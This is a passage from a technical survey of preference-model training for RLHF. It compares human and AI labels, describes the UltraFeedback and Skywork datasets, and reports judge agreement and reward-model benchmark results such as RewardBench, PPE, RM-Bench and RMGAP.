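An AI labeller can also rate each response separately, which avoids position bias. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), separate ratings matched human labels on the TL;DR and Anthropic data more often than direct choices did.

### Policies trained on human and AI labels

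Lee and colleagues trained one preference model on human labels and another on AI labels, first for the TL;DR comparisons and then for Anthropic's helpfulness data. They trained a policy against each preference model. All the policies and preference models were versions of the smallest PaLM 2, while the largest PaLM 2 produced the AI labels. People then ranked the responses without knowing which policy had written them.

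| Comparison of policies | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Summaries averaged 164 characters from the policies trained on AI labels, 161 from those trained on human labels, and 132 from the starting model. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two responses' lengths, then used it to calculate the win rate for responses of equal length. The correction removed about half of the trained policies' advantage on summaries, but the two kinds of label still gave similar results.

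Lee and colleagues measured the AI labeller's 78% agreement on summaries using only comparisons where the human labeller had been very confident. People probably agree more on those comparisons too, which makes the figure hard to compare with the 73–77% at which people agree on this dataset.

Preference models trained on AI labels predicted new human labels less accurately than those trained on human labels. They scored 74.2% on summaries and 67.8% on helpful replies, while the human-trained models scored 79.3% and 76.0%. The human-trained models had an advantage because their training and test labels came from the same groups of people. They may have learned some of those labellers' habits, which would raise their accuracy without making responses better for new readers.

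Training on human and AI labels together did not improve on human labels alone. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained only on human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that adding far more AI labels than human ones might work better.

### Does closer agreement lead to better summaries?

Lee and colleagues tested how much agreement with people matters by training two summarisation policies on AI labels from different prompts. The labels from a prompt with short instructions matched people's 76.1% of the time. Those from a prompt that gave detailed instructions and asked for an explanation matched 78.0% of the time. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction.

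A gain of 1.9 points in agreement therefore seemed to make a noticeable difference. The researchers caution that they compared only two policies and that general conclusions would require more experiments.

A 15-point drop in the AI labeller's agreement with people's labels had little visible effect on the quality of the policy's summaries. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeller, agreement was only 62.7%, but people still preferred the policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest labeller. After the length correction, both figures were 59%.

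The preference model trained on the labels with 76.1% agreement also predicted new human choices more accurately (77.9%) than the one trained on the labels with 78.0% agreement (74.2%). Chance differences between training runs may explain some of these results. A small difference in agreement is therefore a poor guide to which labels will produce the better policy.

### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, released in 2023, was the main early dataset of AI labels for helpfulness. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10. Developers turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one.

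Some of the overall scores were wrong. Staff at Argilla, a data-labelling software company, noticed that some responses with a score of 10 had very negative critiques. Picking winners by overall score therefore meant training a preference model to favour some of the worst responses. Argilla's corrected version used the average of the four separate ratings instead.

GPT-4 also rated some of its own responses, which could bias the labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that AI judges recognise and favour their own text. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so a judge may also favour text from other models that write similarly. A policy trained on labels with this bias would learn to imitate the labeller's style. But GPT-4 was one of the strongest models in the pool, so high ratings for its own responses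 are not enough to show bias.

AI judges sometimes prefer human-written text to machine-written text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), they ranked human-written summaries above those of five language models in 70% to 95% of cases, and crowdworkers did so in 66% to 90%. The researchers took steps to reduce the judges' known biases, so AI labellers used without these precautions may behave differently.

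UltraFeedback is still useful training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate preference model on each of several dozen public datasets and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The UltraFeedback model averaged 68.8, about the same as the model trained on NVIDIA's human-labelled HelpSteer3 (68.2) and well above the HelpSteer2 model (63.6). But UltraFeedback has many more comparisons than HelpSteer2, and many of the benchmark labels were also produced automatically.

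### Combining human and AI labels

Training on all the public datasets together gave a score of 68.9, slightly lower than training on the best single dataset did. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI concluded that more comparisons would not help unless the labels improved. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and built a process for checking them.

The first stage covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds. Each round had four steps:

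1. A team of fewer than 20 people checked some of the comparisons. They saw a language model's notes on the task and on what a good response should contain. They could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a preference model on AI labels and tested it on the human-verified comparisons.
3. They searched the unchecked data for comparisons similar to those the preference model had got wrong, taking up to eight for each error. They took fewer for correct predictions, depending on the model's confidence. A correct prediction made with 60% confidence led to four new comparisons, and one made with 90% confidence led to one.
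4. Several language models labelled the new comparisons, and the researchers combined their answers. Each prompt included up to eight similar comparisons with human-verified labels as examples.

The second stage covered the remaining data and needed no further human labelling. It used the best preference model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified comparisons. The AI labellers judged a comparison again only when the first-stage model disagreed with its existing label.

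A label stayed in the dataset only if it matched the choice of the human-trained model and that of either the best model or the AI labellers. This left 26 million of the 40 million comparisons.

The researchers also reversed some of the rejected labels, so that the former loser became the winner. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of the reversed ones.

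People checked only a small share of the data, but their choices affected all of it. They prioritised comparisons with a fairly objective answer and discarded those they could not decide. The method is therefore better suited to correcting errors than to recording differences in taste.

### More labels or better labels

In an experiment on an early version with 16 million comparisons, Liu and colleagues separated the effect of more data from that of better labels. The table gives average benchmark scores for the starting data and after eight rounds of the first stage.

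| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI labellers and a preference model only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, including reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unfiltered comparisons in the second stage did not raise the score above the starting model's. With human guidance, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

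A single-round test supports the same conclusion. Filtering new data with AI labellers alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI labellers similar human-labelled examples gave 0.9 points more than AI filtering without them.

But the advantage of human labels depended on how much help people had when labelling. In another experiment, the starting model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. When people also had the language model's notes, the score reached 72.1, and with the full set of guidelines and tools it reached 74.2. Scores for the three groups of comparisons could differ by up to 0.6 points for other reasons, so the unaided labels may not have helped.

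Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified comparisons in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison between people and AI favoured methods that used AI tools and detailed guidelines, because the people who made the original labels had used them too. The gap between objective and subjective comparisons is more informative, as AI labellers without guidance did much worse on the subjective ones.

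### How well current models match people

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as labellers, many of them released in 2026. None had special training for the task. The table shows how often three of the strongest matched the existing human labels, leaving out ties.

| Human labels | Kimi K3 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 72.9% | 70.5% | 69.2% |
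| Anthropic chat replies | 64.2% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 76.0% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.0% | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| SHP votes | 59.6% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Kimi K3 matched the human labels 72% of the time on the TL;DR data and 63% on the Anthropic data, about as often as another person does. These rates are only roughly comparable with the human ones because the samples differ, and Cao and colleagues had used one of the models to help select theirs. The TL;DR results also can't be compared directly with PaLM 2's 78%, which covered only comparisons with confident human labels.

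Labels made by another model are not always easier to match than labels made by people. Qwen3.6 agreed with 79.8% of the labels in UltraFeedback but only 62.6% of those in Nectar, and both datasets were labelled by AI.

To find out why labellers disagree, Cao and colleagues asked the models to compare the two responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and humour. When two models chose different winners, they still gave the same answer on 85.9% of the qualities. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the other more insightful.

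The 85.9% agreement rate covers only the qualities on which both models gave the same answer in both response orders, which were about a fifth of the total. Agreement was lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

Seven people judged 23 of the comparisons, most of which the researchers had picked because models disagreed. The majority of people and the majority of models gave the same answer on 54 of 55 questions about individual qualities, but they chose the same overall winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where people had a majority choice. In these cases, people and models mostly noticed the same differences but weighed them differently.

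If so, developers should be able to improve agreement by changing the importance of each quality. Cao and colleagues did this with a formula fitted to the labels in each dataset:

P(A beats B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the AI labeller found more of that quality in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if its answer was unclear. Each weight w sets how much its quality counts, and b is a constant.

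Across 17 datasets, average agreement with the existing labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each dataset, the method worked better than further training for all four models tested. But the strongest model, Kimi K3, gained little on the older datasets, with increases of 0.6 points on TL;DR and 0.9 on the Anthropic data. Its remaining disagreements may come mostly from noise in the human labels, or from preferences that a fixed set of weights cannot express.

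Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two people checked an AI judge's verdicts on 741 facts from meeting summaries. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other on completeness, but not on conciseness or faithfulness to the source. Judging faithfulness poorly is a serious weakness in a summary labeller, because it can then prefer a fluent summary that contains an invented fact.

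Experts do not always agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares two AI judges with the average of two experts on three qualities of emotional-support replies. The judges' agreement with that average, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.63 to 0.72, while the two experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. An average is easier to match than a single rating, so the AI judges did not necessarily outperform the experts.

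### Cost and consistency

The strongest argument for AI labels is that they cost less. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for one summary comparison would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including an explanation and a second run with the order of the summaries swapped. A commercial human-labelling service would have charged about $0.67. The estimate leaves out the cost of training people and of setting up the AI labeller.

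AI labelling is also easier to scale. Liu and colleagues' human team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, checking all 40 million comparisons would have taken more than 250 years.

AI labellers can be more consistent with one another than people are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, judged pairs of research ideas. The two models agreed with each other 82% of the time, two people 44%, and a person and a model 64% to 65%. In most disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other chose an idea. Opposite choices were rare in every group. Comparing research ideas is a different task from judging helpfulness.

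Consistent labels can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with human ratings. Human labels have problems too. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded choices, and AI judges facing a similar test relied on superficial cues.

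### Shared errors and minority preferences

When many people label a dataset, some of their individual mistakes cancel out. An AI labeller that misses a certain kind of error is likely to miss it in every similar comparison, so collecting more labels from the same model does not help, and the preference model learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The standard formula for correlated errors shows how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

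effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five. The most accurate judges' errors were more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that models from different companies share errors, and that these shared errors remained when the researchers switched to each company's more advanced model. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences predicted people's choices between replies containing adverts better than a majority vote of eight AI judges did.

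AI labels can also hide minority preferences that human labels would show. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, about 40% of human labels across many similar pairs will favour the long answer.

If 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, an AI labeller matches the human labels most often by always picking the short answer. But its labels then leave out the 40% who prefer the long answer, and training on them keeps widening the gap between the preference model's scores for the two answers. Soft labels, which record the labeller's confidence, avoid this only if that confidence happens to match the split among people.

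Labels made with human guidance may still not fully capture minority preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own guidelines, which made labels more consistent.

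## Accuracy on held-out comparisons and on new kinds of data

A preference model has to score responses that nobody has labelled. Researchers estimate how well it will do this by testing it on comparisons they kept out of training. If those comparisons come from the same project as the training data, the test measures how well the model predicts its own labellers' choices. A test with different labellers, a different kind of text or a different definition of a good response is harder, and measures how much of what the model learned applies elsewhere.

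### Held-out comparisons from the same project

Bai and colleagues usually trained on 95% of Anthropic's comparisons and tested on the other 5%. Large models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were right about 72% of the time. The researchers summarised the results in a formula, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

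If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. In the TL;DR project, doubling the data had a similar effect, but doubling the model's size added 1.8 points.

Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the TL;DR comparisons and found no simple formula that fitted the models' accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. The researchers suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries.

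On the chat data, the models' accuracy was slightly higher for the first reply in a conversation and almost constant for later replies.

### Calibration

Bai and colleagues held out 35% of the data instead of 5% to have more comparisons for testing calibration. They grouped these comparisons by the gap between the two responses' scores and checked how often the higher-scoring response was the preferred one. For models trained only on helpfulness, these rates closely followed the Bradley–Terry formula.

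Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, which means people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores predicted.

If a preference model is well calibrated, developers can use a rise in score to predict how often people will prefer the new replies. For example, if a policy's replies score 1 point higher than the starting model's, people similar to the labellers should prefer them about 73% of the time. But the calibration test covers only the kinds of reply and the range of scores in the dataset, and reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce replies outside both.

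The models were also less accurate when both replies were good. Bai and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which both replies scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

Part of this fall would occur even with a perfectly calibrated model, because two very good replies tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model is right only 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2. The researchers give two other possible causes: the dataset contains few very good replies to learn from, and telling a good reply from a slightly better one may take more skill. Their test doesn't distinguish between the three causes. All three matter more as a policy improves, because more of its replies are good.

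### Training on dialogue and summaries together

Bai and colleagues also tested whether one preference model could learn from both chat and summaries. They rewrote each TL;DR comparison as a short conversation in which a person asks for a summary and the assistant provides one. They trained one set of models on the chat data, one on the summaries and one on both. Large models trained on both were as accurate on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

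A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, as did a model trained only on harmlessness when tested on helpfulness. Detailed help with a dangerous request, for example, may be the more helpful of two replies but also the more harmful. Accuracy on one kind of comparison can therefore be a misleading guide to accuracy on another, even when both come from the same company and use similar conversations.

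Mixing the two kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially for large models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 points for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5 points for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that the models may first classify the request and then score the reply by the matching standard.

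A model trained on chat and summaries could do the same. Doing well on both would show that it can apply a different standard to each, but not that it has learned a general idea of quality that would carry over to a third kind of text.

### New labellers

A preference model may learn the habits of the people who labelled its data. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with InstructGPT by splitting their labellers into five groups, then training on four groups and testing on the fifth, until each group had been held out once. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set.

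The loss of about 3 points suggests that most of what the models learned was common to all the labellers. The test shows that the models did not depend on a few individuals. But because OpenAI had selected all the labellers in the same way and given them the same instructions, the test provides little evidence about users who never saw those instructions.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues took preference models trained only on Reddit posts and tested them on pairs of news summaries, keeping the same definition of a good summary. The table shows how often different methods chose the same summary as a labeller. In each column, both summaries in a pair come from the same model, which had 6.7 billion parameters and no training on human preferences.

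| Method | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Preference model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Preference model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 64.8% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 55.2% |

The larger preference model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other, on both kinds of text. For news, the agreement rate between labellers has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the model may be a few points better or worse than a person.

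The preference model beat the simple rule of choosing the longer summary by 12.8 points on Reddit posts but only 4.1 points on news. The news summaries averaged about 300 characters and varied widely in length, whereas most Reddit summaries were short and similar in length.

On news, the model and the length rule chose differently on 35.3% of pairs. The model's 4.1-point advantage has to come from those pairs, so it must have been right on about 56% of them. The same calculation for Reddit gives about 66%. When the model and the rule agreed, they were right about 72% of the time on both kinds of text. The model's ability to recognise a better but shorter summary therefore seems to have carried over only weakly to news.

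The preference model agreed with the majority choice of several labellers on 80% of news pairs, while a single labeller agreed with the majority on 74.5%. Both figures have standard errors of more than 6 points, but they suggest that some of the model's apparent mistakes were cases where an individual labeller disagreed with the majority.

Changing the source of the summaries lowered accuracy more than changing the texts being summarised did. On Reddit summaries from a policy trained with RLHF, the same preference model agreed with labellers only 62.3% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on these summaries, so the pairs were hard for people too.

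### Comparisons written by researchers

All of the tests so far use labellers' choices as the right answer. Bai and colleagues also tested their models on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers wrote to illustrate helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The researchers decided in advance which response was better, so the test shows whether a model trained on crowdworkers' choices also learned what its developers wanted.

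The researchers' preference model chose the response they intended 86% of the time, although it had never seen their labels. People in a separate Google project averaged 75% on the same comparisons.

The model made few confident mistakes. In each of the three worst, it strongly preferred a thorough, well-written but misleading answer to an admission of not knowing the answer.

In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The response the researchers consider better apologises for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other says it has found the answer on a government website and describes the Electoral College in some detail. But it leaves out the two electors each state gets for its senators, and says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are 538, and 270 are needed to win.

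Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote this response, while the preference model had learned only from text written by language models, so unfamiliar text may have caused the error. The labels are another plausible cause, because the company had told crowdworkers to reward honesty but did not expect them to check many facts. A worker who doesn't know the number of electors would probably find the second response far more useful. If so, the model correctly predicted which response workers would choose, even though the researchers preferred the other one.

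### How public benchmarks are built

Each of these tests belongs to one project, so the results are hard to compare. Public benchmarks let developers test many preference models on the same comparisons. The first widely used one, RewardBench, became so easy that it no longer separated the best models, and several harder ones followed.

| Benchmark | Task | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
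| RewardBench 2 | Pick the one good response out of four | Mostly correctness, checked by people, programs or AI |
| PPE, human preferences | Choose between two chatbots' answers | The vote of the user who asked |
| PPE, correctness | Pick right answers to questions on maths, science, code and general knowledge | An answer key or a program |
| RM-Bench | Tell a right response from a subtly wrong one in varying styles | Correctness |
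| JudgeBench | Tell a right answer from a wrong one on hard questions | Correctness |

Of the benchmarks in the table, only the human preference data in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) directly tests whether a model can predict what people like. This data consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. The other benchmarks test whether a model gives higher scores to correct responses, and correctness is only part of being helpful.

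Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2* that they made this choice because people's preferences are subjective. They wanted to test skills that developers try to improve in a policy, and to avoid giving higher scores to models for agreeing with one group's taste. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts are unpublished messages from real chatbot users, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

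The benchmark has six parts, each with its own way of deciding which responses are good:

| Part | Prompts | A good response | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Two AI judges had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked |
| Mathematics | 183 | Gives the right answer | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
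| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps as appropriate | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the user's actual question | The bad responses answer an altered version of it |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several valid answers | People checked |

The factuality labels depend on two AI judges, and the researchers checked only some of the labels by hand. A false claim that both judges missed could therefore count as correct.

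The last part tests whether a model strongly prefers one of several equally good answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a prompt for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a model scores them 5 and 4.5 and gives a wrong answer, "brown", a score of 2. It passes because the gap between the worst right answer and the best wrong one (2.5) is larger than the gap between the right answers (0.5). If "green" scored only 2.5, the model would still rank every right answer above the wrong one, but it would fail because the gap between the right answers would be 2.5 and the gap between "green" and "brown" only 0.5. In reinforcement learning, such a model would push a policy towards always answering "red".

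In the other five parts, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Models that did well on the first RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on the new one. Some of that drop comes from the format. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would need to rank 91% of pairs correctly to pick the good response out of four 75% of the time.

RM-Bench separates content from presentation by giving the same right and wrong responses in plainer and more elaborate styles. The right response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in hard pairs.

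JudgeBench takes its questions from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A person without the relevant expertise could easily prefer the wrong answer, so a model that accurately predicts ordinary users' choices might do badly on JudgeBench.

### Benchmark scores

Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested their own preference models and many others on these benchmarks in 2025, and the table shows some of the results. The last two rows show two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The team also trained the final one on comparisons whose labels they had reversed.

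| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork's earlier model, 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork V2 from Qwen3, 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
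| Skywork V2 from Llama 3.1, 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| The same, with reversed labels | 97.8 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 83.4 |

A high score on the first RewardBench was a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. Three specialised models outscored GPT-4o on it, but GPT-4o predicted human votes better than any of them. As models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, their scores on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes barely changed.

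Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared the same base model or were trained on very similar data. Their rising scores may partly reflect repeated tuning of one approach.

Skywork's earlier model was right on 88.9% of the easy pairs in RM-Bench but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. An overall score would not show this weakness. The Llama version of Skywork V2 scored 97.0% on the easy pairs and 86.5% on the hard ones, so better data greatly reduced the problem.

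On JudgeBench, the best overall results came from models that reason before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2% overall at its highest reasoning setting and 100% on the coding questions. The best Skywork model scored 83.4% overall and 85.7% on coding, but beat o3-mini on general knowledge by 79.9% to 67.5%. A preference model that produces only a score cannot work through a program step by step, although it can use knowledge from its base model.

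Skywork's 2025 models still did well in comparisons published in 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) reports a table in which the Qwen version of Skywork V2 has the highest average, 76.9. That average covers the table's newer benchmarks, including RMB, but not the first RewardBench. According to Skywork's figures, the two Llama versions, which the table omits, would average 84.0 and 87.0 on the same tests. The table includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but none of the leading commercial models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well the best current systems would do.

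Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua also tested whether a preference model's uncertainty can show which of its rankings are likely to be wrong. Their model draws 32 possible scores for each response instead of giving one. If the scores for two responses overlap heavily, the ranking is uncertain. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, the model's accuracy was 80.8% overall and 88.1% after the researchers removed the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain rankings.

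The same approach helped less on PPE's correctness questions, where the average gain was 2.8 points. A model that lacks the knowledge to detect a mistake can have low uncertainty about a wrong answer, so measuring its uncertainty won't reveal the error.

### How much of the gap is noise?

In Skywork's table, nearly all the models that scored above 90 on the first RewardBench scored between 60 and 71 on PPE's human preferences. Only the two Llama versions of Skywork V2 did better. Because people disagree, their votes are noisier than checked answers, and even a perfect preference model would score well below 100 on them.

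Nobody knows exactly how high that limit is for Arena votes, but other datasets show that it could be low. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua found that the judges split on 46% of pairs, with at least one person preferring each response, so a single vote on one of those pairs depends on who casts it.

The best model predicts 79.8% of the votes, so a perfect model would predict at least that many. Noise in the votes can therefore explain at most 20.2 points of any model's shortfall from 100%. INF-ORM scored 64.2%, so at least 15.6 points of its shortfall come from the model itself.

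This argument assumes that the best model had not seen the test votes. Liu and colleagues collected training data from more than 40 public sources, and any overlap with the test would inflate the model's score. The Qwen version had the same size and training data as the first Llama version but scored 6.7 points lower, which shows how much the result depends on the base model. If the Qwen version's 70.6 were the highest reliable score, noise could explain up to 29 points.

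But a model can score low even without noisy labels. INF-ORM also scored only 64.4 on PPE's correctness questions, where an answer key or a program supplies the labels. Much of the drop from RewardBench scores could come from harder comparisons.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that includes a human baseline. It uses 800 pairs of responses from a Chinese AI assistant, each with a known preference from a real user, who either chose between two answers or gave a preference after asking for another answer.

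| Who predicted the user's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten annotators, on average | 82.7% |
| Best preference model trained on similar choices | 76.9% |
| General language models given instructions | 55–65% |

The general models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The annotators could not have predicted the users' choices so often if those choices had been mostly random, so noise in the choices alone can't explain the gap of at least 17 points between the annotators and the general models.

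The annotators had also checked the pairs before the researchers released them. If that process removed choices that seemed odd, 82.7% is higher than people would score on raw votes. This figure is an average over people who worked on this dataset, not a limit for Chatbot Arena, where the users and prompts are different.

The form of the preference model mattered more than the source of its labels. A Bradley–Terry model scored 59.5% when trained on users' reactions to regenerated answers and 61.4% when trained on direct choices between two answers. A generative model that took both answers as input together scored 76.9%, using the same base model and regenerated answers as the 59.5% model. Processing both answers together may make it easier to detect the differences that led a user to choose one.

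### Following stated preferences

The benchmarks above treat one response as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a preference model changes its ranking when the user asks for something different.

Language models write four responses to a prompt, each in a different style. A style is defined by its formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and organisation, each set to one of five levels. The differences in level between any two styles must add up to at least eight steps, so that no two responses are too alike.

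A language model then takes all four responses and writes a new prompt to suit each one. In an example about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suits a short, formal response, and a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop suits a long, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which should not change the ranking.

The benchmark contains 1,097 of these sets. A preference model that always ranked the four responses in the same order, whatever the stated preference, would be right on exactly half of the pairs and pick the best response a quarter of the time (last row of the table).

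| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 from Qwen3, 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, rating each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Always the same order | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The best models clearly take the user's request into account, but they still pick the wrong response about half the time. Qwen3 was much more accurate when it ranked all four responses together than when it rated them separately, but its full ranking usually changed when the prompt was reworded. This is a strict test, because swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a change even if the top response stays the same.

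The Llama version of Skywork V2 beat the Qwen version on every benchmark in Skywork's table but scored slightly lower than it here, with 68.0% on pairs and 46.6% on the best of four. A model that is better at recognising generally good responses is not necessarily better at matching responses to particular requests.

Skywork's model did worst on reasoning prompts, where it got 65.9% of pairs right. The researchers had checked that the mathematics and code were correct, so the responses in each pair differed only in style. They suggest that proofs and programs can vary less in style, which makes the right choice harder to recognise.

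Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses in RMGAP. Two AI reviewers checked them, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. The response counted as correct is the one the prompt was written for, but real users with the same request might sometimes prefer another. Without a human score on the same task, it is hard to say how far 49% is below the achievable level.

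Real users also leave many preferences unstated. Hong and colleagues gave their judges a short profile of each user, with details such as age group, education and how often the person used AI. The profiles raised accuracy for all 19 models, by 10.7 points on average, on pairs that differed mainly in how well the style suited the user. They did not help overall on pairs where the choice depended on the user's current situation or underlying need.

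With user profiles, the best preference model's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the annotators' 82.7%. The annotators had not seen the profiles, so they had worked out most of what the users wanted from the conversation alone.

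## Which features of a response raise its score

Benchmarks measure how often a preference model ranks responses correctly, but not which features of a response it relies on. Researchers look for these features in two ways. In a controlled edit, they change one thing about a response and score it again, so any difference in the score must come from the change. In a statistical audit, they search existing human comparisons for features that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. An audit can cover many features at once, but it finds only correlations. If the chosen responses often contain bullet points, labellers may like bullet points, or the models that use them may give better answers.

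### Edits to summaries

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Their 6.7-billion-parameter preference model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 79.4% of the time. Other labellers, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the improved one 84.1% of the time.

The researchers also swapped the roles of people in summaries, for example by changing "he lied to her" to "she lied to him". The larger model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases and the smaller model in 92.9%. A swap leaves the length and most of the words unchanged, so the models must have used the sentence's meaning, although some swapped summaries may also read oddly on their own.

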